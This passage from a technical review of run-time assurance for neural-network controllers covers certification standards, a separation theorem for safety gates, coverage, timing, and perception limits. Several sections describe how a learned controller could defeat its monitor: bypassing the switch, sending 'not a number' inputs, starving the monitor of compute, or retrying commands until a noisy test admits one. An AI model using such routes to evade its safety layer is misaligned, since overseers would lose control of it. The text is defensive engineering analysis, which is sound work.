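Engineers already know how to produce evidence for each premise. A pre-flight check can establish the starting state. Engineers can trace the wiring and data paths to show that no command bypasses the safety layer. The admission rule is a precise requirement, so they can use ordinary software verification for the monitor and the switch, and the methods for computing recoverable sets for the fallback. Without a safety layer, they would have to show that the network never gives a dangerous command in any state the machine could reach.

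Any of these premises can fail in a real machine, so an applicant has to demonstrate them. Goodloe sets the same condition for monitoring in general in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, arguing that it can protect a system that conventional methods cannot assure, but only if the monitor itself is trustworthy.

### The basis in existing practice

Run-time assurance combines two arrangements that aircraft designers were using long before anyone proposed them for neural networks: a simple monitor that disconnects a complex component or marks its output as invalid, and a backup that takes over when the main component fails. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first edition of ARP 4754, the recommended practice for developing civil aircraft, already listed both in 1996.

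The airborne software standard, DO-178C, covers safety monitoring in section 2.4.3, which the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists under "Architectural Considerations". The section lets developers assign a lower software level to a function if a suitable monitor watches it. This is allowed because a monitor turns a wrong output into a missing one, and the loss of a function is often less dangerous than its malfunction. The section also sets requirements for the monitor's own software level, its fault coverage, and its independence from the function it watches.

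Fenn and colleagues spell out what current practice requires in these three respects when a level A safety layer surrounds a learned function:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C. Designers may claim this reduction only once, so they can't claim it here if they have already used it at a higher level of the design.
- The monitor must correctly detect all of the function's failure conditions under all operating conditions.
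- No failure of the function may cause the monitor to fail.

They think designers can achieve the required independence by isolating the monitor, but they doubt whether a learned function can meet the other two conditions. The answer about the software level may change because the first issue of ED-324, the draft standard for machine learning, should cover level C.

Whether a monitor can detect every failure depends on what counts as a failure. If any wrong output counts, the monitor has to determine the right output for every input, which would make it as complex as the network. Fenn and colleagues point out that a monitor can avoid this by checking the output against fixed criteria, but someone then has to define a safe output. For a controller, the recoverable set supplies the definition. A command is a dangerous failure only if it would take the system out of that set. The monitor doesn't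 have to detect poor performance that keeps the system inside the set, such as choosing a very slow route.

The source of the switching criteria also matters. Fenn and colleagues warn that if designers test a network and program the monitor to switch in the conditions where the network performs badly, the requirements for a level A monitor would come from work done at a lower level of rigour. A trigger threshold calculated from the machine's dynamics and the fallback's abilities avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the network's test results.

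The four premises require nothing of the network, so the level C minimum doesn't follow from them. It makes most sense as a safeguard in case one of them is wrong. Standards outside aviation can be less strict. *IEC 61508*, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry, requires sufficient independence between a component and the mechanism that monitors it. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), developers who analyse the failures that could affect both, and remove their causes, can treat the learned component as not safety-related. For road vehicles, *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) takes a position closer to aviation's. It makes the monitor responsible for detecting violations, so the main driving channel can have a lower integrity level, the car industry's equivalent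 of an assurance level.

### The safety layer inherits the assurance level

A level A function still needs a level A safety layer when designers lower the network's level. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues apply the same rule to air taxis in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*.

Suppose a network flying an airliner near the ground commands the nose sharply down. If the monitor wrongly accepts the command, it goes straight to the elevators, and the aircraft crashes as it would without a monitor. The same happens if the switch sticks on the network's side or the input check lets a false altitude through. The fallback needs the same level of assurance even if it flies for only a few seconds a year, because the aircraft's safety depends on it during those seconds.

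The safety layer can also cause an accident by acting when it shouldn't, for example by pulling up during a landing. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, Brat and Pai (2023) therefore recommend that developers identify the hazards the monitor itself introduces and include them in the safety analysis of the whole aircraft. Their recommendations, written for NASA to inform the FAA, base the rigour required of the safety layer on the worst outcome it is meant to prevent, and never set it below that required of the system it monitors. They add that using run-time assurance does not relieve developers of their responsibilities for the monitored system.

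This inheritance depends heavily on the safety layer being simple. Brat and Pai require the layer to be easier to specify and validate than the system it supervises. Fenn and colleagues note that current practice assumes a monitor costs far less to develop and assure than the function it monitors, but they expect this to be hard to achieve when the function is a neural network.

### The separation theorem

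The four premises are stated as certainties, but real sensors are noisy, and a gust may exceed the maximum strength that a proof assumes. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the argument that allows for such risks. The "generator" can be any source of proposed commands, including a neural network.

Suppose a system runs for T steps. At step t its true state is xₜ, which the safety layer may not know exactly. Let V(xₜ) be the set of viable commands, meaning those that keep the system within its limits and leave the fallback able to recover. Before checking the network's command, the gate (the monitor and switch together) uses its measurements to certify a set of commands, Aₜ. The gate passes the network's command to the actuators if it is in Aₜ; otherwise, the fallback takes over.

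For the vehicle approaching a wall, such a set is a range of accelerations. The vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and its sensor reads 38 m to the wall. The fallback brakes at 6 m/s², and the next chance to intervene comes in 0.2 s. If the reading is exact, any acceleration up to 0.96 m/s² leaves enough room to stop. If the sensor can read 1 m too long, the true distance could be 37 m, and the limit falls to −0.49 m/s², so the vehicle must already be braking gently. The gate then certifies every command from full braking up to −0.49 m/s², and the network may output any of them.

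The gate makes an error at step t if Aₜ contains even one command that is not viable. Call this event Bₜ:

Bₜ: Aₜ ⊄ V(xₜ).

Let αₜ be an upper limit on the probability of Bₜ, given everything the gate has observed so far. Let η be the residual risk of the design-time proof, such as the chance of a gust stronger than the proof allows for. The theorem is then

P(violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

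The bound holds for every network, even an adversarial one that has access to the true state, the sensor noise and the certified set, and uses them to try to cause a crash. Swapping one network for another during a run doesn't change the bound.

Suppose that the gate makes no error during the run and that the assumptions of the design-time proof hold. At each step, either the network's command is in the certified set, and therefore viable, or the fallback takes over after the gate has admitted only viable commands until then. The design-time proof covers both cases, so the system stays within its limits.

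A violation can therefore occur only if the gate makes an error at some step or the design-time proof fails. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, which gives the formula. The network can influence which states the system visits, but each αₜ holds for any history, so the network cannot raise the total.

It matters that the gate certifies a whole set at once. Many gates instead run a statistical test on each proposed command. Wan and colleagues give an example in which every available command is bad and each has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the network keeps proposing commands until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that a bad command gets through within ten attempts is

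1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If a test wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe commands and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of 50 unsafe commands is 92%. The network needn't be malicious to make repeated attempts, since a planner may generate several candidates and try the next one after each rejection. If the test is always wrong about all the commands together, the chance stays at 5% however many attempts the network makes. Without any assumption about independence, the worst case for ten attempts is 50%.

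With a certified set, the number of attempts doesn't matter, because the set either contains a bad command or doesn't. The worst possible network proposes a bad command whenever the set contains one, so the probability that it gets a bad command past the monitor equals the probability of Bₜ. No weaker condition could therefore guarantee the same limit on bad commands for every network. Wan and colleagues do not call the condition necessary for safety itself, because a command that is not viable lacks a proof of safety but may be harmless.

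This works even if the monitor never lists the set. The probe step, which predicts the next state under one command, implicitly defines the set of commands it would accept. If the prediction is a fixed calculation that never accepts a bad command, the network can retry any number of times without getting a bad one accepted.

The sum grows with the length of the run. A gate that makes five decisions a second makes 18,000 in an hour, so an error risk of one in a million at each step would allow a violation probability of up to 1.8% an hour, before adding η. Wan and colleagues recommend keeping statistics out of the admission step altogether. The gate first estimates a region of states, with at most a probability Γ that the true state ever leaves the region during the run. It then uses a fixed calculation to certify only commands that are viable everywhere in the region, as the vehicle's gate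 did by allowing for a distance of 37 m. The bound becomes

P(violation) ≤ Γ + η.

What the sensors can observe determines how small Γ can be without the gate rejecting nearly everything. With perfect knowledge of the state, Γ is zero and only η remains, which is the classical guarantee of the Simplex architecture.

The theorem requires that the network have no route to the actuators except through the gate, and that its unverified claims cannot enlarge the certified set. For example, if the gate skipped its checks whenever the network reported high confidence, a network that always reported high confidence could take any action. Using the network's suggestions to narrow the set is harmless. The theorem covers only one gate, so a machine with separate gates for steering and braking would need further analysis.

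The theorem takes the viable set and η as given. Calculating them is most of the engineering difficulty, and Wan and colleagues don't address how to do it. By the theorem, the network contributes nothing to the bound, but a designer still has to show that the bound is small.

### Replacing the network without repeating the safety case

Suppose an operator retrains a learned autopilot every month on the latest flight data. Wan and colleagues conclude from the theorem that each new version can fly without a new safety argument, as long as the developers don't change the state estimate, the admission calculation or the fallback.

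A worse network would only trigger the fallback more often. The operator can see this in the record of interventions and go back to the previous version of the network.

ASTM aims more modestly to keep rework small. A new network may need more processor time or send its commands in a different format, so engineers would have to check that the safety layer still gets the processor time and command format it was designed for. They would also have to reopen the safety case if the machine changed. If worn brakes reduced the vehicle's deceleration from 6 to 5 m/s², its stopping distance from 20 m/s would rise from 33.3 m to 40 m, and the old threshold would trigger the fallback too late. Engineers would also have to reopen the safety case if the operator wanted to use a new network in conditions the monitor and fallback were never designed for, such as icing.

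The benefit also depends on how much authorities require of the network. If a network inside a level A safety layer must reach level C, every retrained version would presumably need new level C evidence. The operator would still avoid the level A work, but monthly updates would be much less attractive. Replacing the network freely is realistic only where the authority treats it as having no safety role, as *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* suggests for industrial systems.

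### What "only the monitor" includes

The phrase "certify only the monitor" understates the work. The argument relies on all of the following, and an applicant has to produce evidence for each:

- The input checks, together with any data preparation that the monitor uses. Developers often clean and rescale data before it reaches a network, and it is tempting to give the monitor the same prepared data. Fenn and colleagues point out that the code that prepares it would then need the monitor's assurance level.
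- The switch.
- The fallback controller. Brat and Pai want developers to verify that it is correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor might call on it.
- Sensors that the monitor can trust. Torens and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system that uses ADS-B, a radio service through which aircraft broadcast their own positions. A faulty or malicious transmitter can broadcast a false one, so the system must confirm the report with a second sensor at least every ten seconds. The two must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile in range and 200 feet in altitude, among other conditions, before the system may manoeuvre automatically on the strength of the report.
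- The computing hardware, including the processor, memory and power supply. If the network shares a processor with the monitor, the developer has to show that it can't use up the monitor's computing time or overwrite its memory. The FAA tool notes that DO-178C extends the analysis of such partitioning to multicore processors.
- The model of the physical system. The recoverable set, the trigger threshold and the proof about the fallback all come from equations that describe how the machine moves. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if the real machine departs significantly from those equations, and flawless software in the monitor would not make up for the difference.

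## Under what conditions does the argument hold?

Because the argument is valid, a machine with a safety layer can exceed its safety limits only if one of the premises is false. On a real machine, a premise can be false for many reasons, most of which have little to do with the network. The brakes may be worn, the fallback may never have been proved safe for the current weather, or another program may be using the processor the monitor needs.

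### A monitor and a fallback must both be available

ASTM gives a procedure for working out coverage, the conditions in which the safety layer can do its job. The designer starts from all the conditions in which the machine is expected to operate. For each fallback controller i, the designer finds the set D_RFᵢ of conditions in which analysis before deployment shows that this fallback keeps the machine safe. For each monitor j, the set D_Mⱼ contains the conditions in which that monitor can detect misbehaviour. Coverage is then

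D_RTA = (D_RF₁ ∪ D_RF₂ ∪ …) ∩ (D_M₁ ∪ D_M₂ ∪ …).

The formula takes the union (∪) within each group because one working monitor and one working fallback are enough. It takes the intersection (∩) of the two groups because a monitor alone can detect danger but not prevent it, and a fallback never gets control unless a monitor is working.

Suppose the vehicle approaching a wall has a distance sensor with a range of 60 m. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the trigger threshold reaches 60 m at a speed of about 25 m/s. At higher speeds, the sensor would detect the wall too late for the brakes to stop the vehicle. Suppose also that engineers have tested the brakes only on dry roads. The argument then covers only dry roads at speeds up to about 25 m/s. On a wet road at 15 m/s, the monitor would detect the wall in time, but nobody has shown that the fallback could stop the vehicle.

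Nagarajan and colleagues give designers two ways to deal with such gaps: develop another monitor or fallback, or forbid operation there. A second fallback that relied on braking at only 3 m/s² would extend coverage to wet roads at speeds up to just under 18 m/s, and driving faster in the wet would remain forbidden. ASTM notes that coverage can also be split into disconnected regions. For example, an aircraft might have coverage while hovering and in fast forward flight but not in between, and would have to cross the unprotected region on every trip.

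The formula can overstate coverage when a machine faces several hazards. An aircraft might have a monitor that detects the ground and a fallback that only avoids other aircraft. If the designer counted both as available at low altitude, the formula would count low flight as covered, even though the aircraft could still hit a hill. Nagarajan and colleagues require that the monitor trigger a *suitable* fallback. Designers can ensure this by calculating coverage separately for each hazard and allowing operation only where all the results overlap.

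Outside coverage the network may still fly well, but the safety layer no longer limits what happens if it doesn't. ASTM therefore requires designers to ensure that the system operates only within coverage. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, similarly proposes that a learned controller keep its authority only while the assumptions behind its safety case hold. The vehicle's monitor must therefore watch for rain as well as walls. It needs a separate trigger threshold for the edge of coverage, set so that it acts before the road gets wet, because the dry-road fallback has no proof of safety after that.

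### A safe state must exist and be within reach

A recovery has to end in a state where the machine can safely stay. Hobbs and colleagues point out that ground vehicles and aircraft that land vertically can come to rest in a safe location. The location matters because a car stopped on a level crossing is still in danger.

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback may be to fly in a circle. The circle must be clear of hills and other traffic, and the aircraft burns fuel while it waits. The fallback only postpones the problem until a pilot or an automatic landing system takes over, and the safety argument must cover that step too. Waiting can be easier for spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe elliptical paths that a craft can follow around another one in orbit with its engines off, so it uses no fuel. The craft can wait safely on such a path if the ellipse's shorter half-axis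 is at least the minimum separation. In practice a small disturbance would push it off the path, so they recommend a controller that draws it back, or a proof that covers a wider region around the path.

What counts as a safe state also depends on whom the limits protect. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo delivery by uncrewed aircraft. If the aircraft breaches its geofence, the safety layer terminates the flight to keep it from flying over a populated area. This can be an acceptable fallback when the limits protect people on the ground, even if the aircraft is destroyed, but not on an aircraft with passengers.

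ASTM allows a human to act as the fallback, and flight-test programmes often rely on a safety pilot who has little to do but watch for trouble. A human fallback is much weaker in routine service. A certified fallback must either have a command ready or alert the monitor, and a pilot who is unconscious cannot do either.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while an instructor in another aircraft repeatedly ordered the student to recover. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system then pulled the F-16 out of the dive. That system treats the pilot as the uncertified component, so it is hard to see why the same pilot should count as certified when serving as the fallback for an automatic controller.

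Even an alert person needs time to take over. Suppose a driver takes 2 s to start braking after an alarm, and the network accelerates the vehicle until then. In that time the vehicle covers 44 m and reaches 24 m/s, and it then needs another 48 m to stop. The trigger threshold therefore rises from 38.7 m to 92 m, and at that distance most alarms on an ordinary street would be false. A human works better as an extra layer behind an automatic fallback, as in Vukas's learning autopilot.

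### The physical model must match the machine

The vehicle's recoverable set depends on the assumption that its brakes deliver 6 m/s². Suppose that they deliver only 3 m/s² because the road is wet. At 20 m/s the monitor still triggers at 38.7 m, exactly as designed. The vehicle covers 4.04 m during the delay and reaches 20.4 m/s, which leaves 34.7 m for braking. It hits the wall at

√(20.4² − 2 × 3 × 34.7) ≈ 14.4 m/s,

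or 52 km/h. It would have needed a threshold of 73.4 m to stop in time. The monitor, the switch and the fallback software all did what their specifications required, so no amount of software testing would have revealed the problem.

Much smaller errors matter too. If the brakes deliver 5.5 m/s², a shortfall of about 8%, the vehicle still hits the wall at 5.9 m/s (21 km/h). A monitor could detect the shortfall by comparing actual and expected deceleration, but only after braking has begun, when there is no distance to spare.

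One remedy is a more detailed model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that building one can be exhausting, and that the result is sometimes less accurate than the simpler model it replaces. The alternative is to keep a simple model and add a term w for everything it leaves out, such as wind or varying friction:

ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w.

The designer states a set W that must contain every disturbance the machine will meet, and then requires the proof to hold for all of them. For a safety filter, the condition on the command u becomes

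∇h(x)·(f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0 for every w in W.

There are infinitely many of these conditions, but they are linear in w, so if W has flat sides and corners, the filter needs to check only the corners. For instance, if the north and east wind components can each range from −10 to 10 m/s, W has four corners. A monitor that simulates the fallback can instead calculate every state the machine might reach under disturbances in W. One fast method encloses these states in a box by running a single simulation of a related system with twice as many variables.

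Allowing for disturbances makes the monitor more cautious. If W includes braking as weak as 3 m/s², the threshold is always 73.4 m, so on a dry road the monitor intervenes 34.7 m earlier than it needs to. The guarantee also covers only disturbances in W, so ice that cuts braking to 1 m/s² would still cause a crash.

The parcel robot built by Jäger and colleagues shows how much a proof can omit about the hardware. Their equations left out wheel slip, motor delays and acceleration limits. After running simulations with the same equations, they drove the real robot around circular tracks and injected faults at random. The table adds up their results for three fallback set-ups and three track curvatures.

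| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

A more realistic simulation, with wheel slip and sensor noise, had suggested that ten steps would be enough, but on the real robot only fifteen steps prevented every violation. Jäger and colleagues found that number by trial and error rather than from the proof, and they want to replace the tuning by including the missing physical effects in the analysis. There were also too few trials to replace a proof. If the interventions were independent and equally likely to fail, 70 interventions without a violation would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 4% per intervention.

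### Every delay must have an upper limit

ASTM requires designers to account for all the time that passes between the sensor input and the end of the recovery. This includes the time to notice that the system has crossed the threshold, choose a fallback, start it, switch to it and carry out the manoeuvre. The vehicle's allowance of 0.2 s covers only the period before braking starts. It might be made up as follows:

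- age of the distance reading: 40 ms
- wait for the next check: 50 ms
- calculation: 10 ms
- operation of the switch: 20 ms
- build-up of brake pressure: 80 ms

Each of these figures has to be a maximum. If another program delays the calculation by 0.1 s, the vehicle travels 6.09 m before braking and reaches 20.6 m/s. It then hits the wall at 5.7 m/s, even on a dry road with good brakes.

Average decision times are weak evidence of safety. In the hardware trials of Jäger and colleagues, the slowest of 81,749 decisions took about 147 times as long as the average. It still finished in time, but a slower one may be possible, and they call for a formal timing analysis, which finds the longest path through the program and the longest time the processor could need for it. This analysis is much easier for a monitor that looks up a stored result than for one that solves an optimisation problem or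 calculates reachable states, because the time these calculations take can depend on the situation.

Designers can also set a deadline after which the system rejects any network command the monitor hasn't approved, much as Black-Box Simplex keeps its old plan when a check runs late. The fallback's command must be ready by then, and the threshold must allow for the lost time. To detect a monitor that has stopped, Hobbs and colleagues suggest checking for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that a working component sends at regular intervals.

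The duration of the recovery matters because the surroundings can change in the meantime. The vehicle needs 3.4 s to brake to a halt. If the obstacle is a lorry that reverses towards the vehicle during that time, the stopping distance the monitor calculated is no longer enough.

### The network must not get around the safety layer

The proof covers only the commands that pass through the switch. Wan and colleagues consider a network that can bypass the switch and write directly to the actuators with probability p. The risk of a violation is at least p times the rate at which the network issues bad commands, and nothing in the safety argument limits that rate. Suppose a fault opens such a bypass once in a million flight hours, and in one case in ten the network then commands something catastrophic. This alone produces a risk of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target for a single catastrophic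 failure condition on a large aircraft.

The network might bypass the switch and contact a motor controller directly through a maintenance connector, a second address on the data bus or a software update. Engineers can close most of these routes by giving only the switch a physical connection to the actuators, or the electronic keys that the actuators require.

The network can also undermine the fallback indirectly, in ways that are harder to find. If the safety layer checks only the vehicle's speed while the network also controls the steering, the network can drive onto gravel, where the brakes can no longer slow the vehicle at 6 m/s². A network that controls a drone's route can drain the battery until the fallback has too little power left to fly home. Either the safety layer must limit these actions as well, or the proof for the fallback must account for their worst effects.

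The network can also disable the monitor without reaching the actuators, by sending the monitor data it cannot handle. One example is "not a number", the value computers produce when a calculation has no valid result. In standard computer arithmetic, the comparison "less than 38.7" is false for this value, so a monitor that triggers only when the comparison is true would never intervene, whatever the real distance. ASTM lists a check for this value among the input manager's tasks.

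A third danger is that the network takes computing resources the monitor needs. Neural networks need a lot of computing power, so designers may want to run everything on one powerful processor. Fixed time slots and memory protection keep the programs apart, but on a multicore chip they may still compete for the shared memory connection, and heavy traffic from the network can slow the monitor down. A separate processor for the safety layer avoids this but adds weight and wiring. It should also have a power supply that a fault in the network's computer cannot bring down. ASTM recommends partitioning but does not cover the integration of hardware and software, so an applicant has to look elsewhere for methods of producing evidence about it.

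### The gate must withstand repeated proposals

Retrying can get an unsafe command past a monitor that tests commands one at a time. In the earlier example, where every option was unsafe and the errors were independent, a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each command became a 40% chance of accepting at least one within ten tries and a 92% chance within 50.

The errors can be independent even though the machine is in the same state throughout. In Wan and colleagues' example, the state has many components, and the sensors measure each with separate noise. The test for each command looks at only one component. If the network resubmits a rejected command, the test rejects it again because it uses the same noisy reading. A different command is tested against a different reading, and eventually one of the readings is wrong by enough to let a bad command through.

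The classical Simplex architecture largely avoids the problem, because the network makes one proposal per step and the fallback takes over if the monitor rejects it. Modern planners often work through a list of candidates instead. A designer could limit the planner to k tries per step and tighten the test to an error rate of 5%/k, which is 0.5% for ten tries and 0.1% for 50. The total risk in one step would then be at most 5%, whether or not the errors were independent, but the stricter test would also reject more safe commands. The limit may also fail, since a network with a copy of the test and the sensor readings could try thousands of candidates internally and submit only one that passes.

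The certified set from the separation theorem removes the benefit of retrying. If C is the region that should contain the true state, the gate certifies only the commands that are viable everywhere in it:

A = ⋂ V(x), taken over all x in C.

All the risk then lies in the estimate of C, which must be right about all the measured quantities at once. Wan and colleagues warn against combining separate 95% intervals, because with 13 independent quantities the chance that every interval is correct is only 0.95¹³, or about 51%. To have 95% confidence in all 13 together, the engineer must widen each interval from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations on either side, if the errors are normally distributed. Wider intervals make the region larger, so fewer commands are viable everywhere in it and the fallback takes over more often.

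### The changeover must itself be safe

Switching between two controllers can be unsafe even if each is safe on its own. Suppose a fallback autopilot corrects altitude partly by adding up past errors, as many conventional controllers do. While the network flies 50 m above the fallback's target altitude, the fallback keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. When it takes over, it may push the nose down violently. ASTM requires designers to prevent harmful transients of this kind. A common method is to reset the fallback's stored values at the switch so that its first command matches the current position of the control surfaces.

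On the parcel robot, with a look-ahead of ten steps, neither of the two fallback configurations caused a violation when used alone, across 86 interventions in total. When the monitor could use both, there were three violations in 43 interventions. Jäger and colleagues traced them to direct switches to the faster configuration during a recovery.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, raises a more fundamental objection in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*. He considers adaptive controllers, which learn in flight, as a way to save damaged aircraft. One design would use a conventional controller for normal flight and switch to the adaptive one after damage. Rushby calls automatic switchover "impossible to certify in my view" and adds that pilots would never use a manual switch.

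The objection rests on the difficulty of saying what damage the system must handle. A certification case has to state its assumptions, and Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, finds it almost impossible to state useful ones about damage. For example, part of a wing or tail surface might have come off cleanly or might still be attached and flapping. Without such assumptions, engineers can't specify when the switch should operate or prove that the adaptive controller will cope. Rushby's more general point is that systems for such rare emergencies must work when the crew needs them but must not introduce new malfunctions the rest of the time.

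This switch hands an aircraft in an unknown condition to the learned controller, whereas run-time assurance hands an intact aircraft to the conventional one at a boundary engineers calculated in advance. Rushby accepts the second kind of switch and proposes the Simplex architecture as a solution, with the certified controller's limits as a guardrail. He thinks it could work well for adaptive controllers that improve efficiency in normal flight. Conventional designs may need as many as 30 sets of control settings for different speeds, heights and weights, and engineers must certify each one. Fallback controllers that only had to be safe could need far fewer.

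Others have been more willing to consider automatic takeover in an emergency. In *ASCOS certification case study*, Van der Geest, Post and colleagues tried out a new certification method on an automatic recovery system for out-of-control aircraft, though only as an exercise and not to approve the system. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system does take over automatically in service, but it largely avoids Rushby's problem because it must not start a recovery when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

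Proponents of adaptive control point to accidents such as the one at Sioux City, where the crew of a DC-10 lost all hydraulic power and steered with the engines. Rushby replies that a better aircraft is the better solution. If the damage happens anyway, the guardrail may stop the adaptive controller from making the unusual manoeuvres that could save the aircraft, and the certified fallback was designed for an aircraft with working controls. Rushby suggests that the guardrail could be switched off as a last resort, but acknowledges that this brings back the original problem, because someone or something still has to decide when to do it.

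## What if the monitor cannot see the danger reliably?

A monitor that prevents collisions with walls needs only a distance and a speed, and one that enforces a geofence needs only a position. Conventional sensors measure these with known errors. On a city street, the monitor may also have to distinguish a pedestrian from a car or a drifting plastic bag. Usually only a neural network trained on camera images can do this. If the monitor relies on such a network, the safety layer contains the kind of component the architecture was meant to keep out of it.

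### Why a simple sensor is not enough

Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, contrast a factory robot with a car's emergency braking system. The robot must not hit people, and it can check for this danger by comparing its braking distance with the distance to the nearest object its laser detects. The car has to stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't distinguish the two, and a car that stopped for every object would hardly be usable. Camera images contain the information needed to tell pedestrians from vehicles, but no simple rule about pixel values can extract it.

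Jackson and colleagues think that perception is less reliable than control in cars. The classical Simplex architecture duplicates the controller but not the software that turns raw sensor data into the controller's inputs, so the safety case still depends on that software. They want a monitor that is simple enough to verify, intervenes only when necessary, and prevents collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car can't do all three.

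Snow can make a lidar-based monitor unreliable because lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, detects snowflakes as well as obstacles. A monitor that braked when more than 10% of the lidar points were close could miss a motorcycle that filled less than 10% of the view. A threshold low enough to catch the motorcycle would make the car brake for snow. Filtering out the snowflakes with software would solve this problem, but someone would then have to verify the filter. Existing systems make similar compromises. The radar-based emergency braking in many cars may act too late to prevent a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving, relies on the car's full perception system, which is probably too complex to verify.

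### A limit on telling two situations apart

Better software cannot always solve this problem. The separation theorem assumes that the monitor rarely certifies a bad command, and Wan and colleagues prove a second theorem about when a monitor can meet this assumption.

Suppose an object is lying in the lane just within the vehicle's stopping distance. It is either an empty bag, which the vehicle can safely drive over, or a rock, for which it must brake. The network's command is to drive on. Three quantities matter:

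- α is the probability that the monitor certifies an unsafe command when the object is a rock.
- β is the probability that the monitor refuses to let the vehicle drive on when the object is a bag.
- δ measures how different the sensor readings are in the two situations. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two situations give to any set of readings. It equals 0 if the readings follow the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap.

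The theorem is

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with a bag ahead, where the monitor lets the vehicle drive on with probability 1 − β. The monitor's decision depends only on the readings and possibly some internal randomness, so changing the bag to a rock can lower this probability by at most δ. With a rock ahead, the monitor therefore lets the vehicle drive on with probability at least 1 − β − δ. Driving on is an error in this case, so its probability can't exceed α.

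Suppose a sensor reports "soft" for 90% of bags and 5% of rocks, and "hard" otherwise. Then δ = 0.85, so α + β must be at least 0.15. A monitor that lets the vehicle drive on after every "soft" reading achieves this minimum, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10.

But this monitor lets the vehicle hit one rock in 20. To reduce α to one in a million, it would have to accept only one "soft" reading in 50,000, chosen at random, and it would then brake for 99.998% of bags. The inequality sets only a minimum for β, which here is about 15%, and a real sensor's β may be much higher.

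More readings can help. If the monitor required five "soft" readings in a row, and their errors were independent, α would fall to about 3 in 10 million, but β would be 41%. Independent errors are hard to count on, because a rock covered in wet leaves may look soft every time.

Wan and colleagues also work out a limit for sensors whose average reading depends linearly on the state and whose noise is normally distributed. If the two situations shift the average reading by at most s standard deviations, then after T readings

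δ ≤ s√T / 2.

With s = 0.1, 25 readings give a δ of at most 0.25, so α + β is still at least 0.75. If the vehicle took ten readings a second while moving at 20 m/s, it would travel 50 m while collecting them.

If the sensor measures nothing that differs between the two situations, δ stays at 0 however long the monitor waits. A lidar that records only shape cannot distinguish a bag from a rock of the same shape and size. If a monitor using this lidar let the vehicle drive over 99% of bags, it would also let the vehicle hit at least 99% of rocks. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) shows that corrupted measurements can similarly make the switching condition impossible to evaluate.

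The theorem holds for any method of deciding, including a neural network, but it doesn't rule out safe operation. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the decision. Designers can exclude the dangerous possibility in advance, for example by running the vehicle on a fenced and inspected track. The monitor can restrict the controller to commands that are safe in both situations, such as changing to an empty lane. If no such command exists, the fallback takes over. Designers who accept a fixed amount of risk have other options.

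### A simple detector and a speed limit

In Perception Simplex, a learned system drives the car, while a conventional lidar program in the safety layer checks only whether an obstacle exists. The program therefore doesn't need to recognise pedestrians. If the learned system misses an obstacle that matters, the safety layer brakes to a full stop, whatever the obstacle is. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this earlier design and extends it.

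The detector comes with a proof. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Taller obstacles are therefore detectable from further away. The car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is certain, and this gives a maximum safe speed.

If k = 0.02 and b = 0.1 m, the detector would be certain to find an obstacle 1 m tall from 45 m away, but one 0.5 m tall only from 20 m. With the brakes and delay of the earlier wall example, the speed limit would be about 78 km/h for the taller obstacle and 50 km/h for the shorter one. The designer must therefore decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and limit the car's speed accordingly.

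This design gives up some performance to avoid a perception problem. The safety layer brakes for a parked car in the next lane as it would for one straight ahead. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles either stand still or move away from the car, which leaves it more room. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. That would need a different proof, and Bansal and colleagues leave crossing traffic as an open problem.

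### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

The car would brake less often if the safety layer had lane positions, but the program that finds lanes is usually a neural network. Bansal and colleagues say that certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using such unverified information, but argue that its use can be acceptable under certain conditions.

They draw the driving software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if a fault in the first can spread to the second. The graph must have no loops, and all its paths must end at a single function, such as the planner. Whether the safety layer may use a learned output depends on how the function that produces it relates to the learned obstacle detector, whose mistakes the safety layer is meant to catch:

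- It may use the output of an independent function, with no path to or from the obstacle detector. Lane detection is their example.
- It may not use the output of a function that feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its backup.
- They also exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because the new connection would create a loop that their analysis can't handle.

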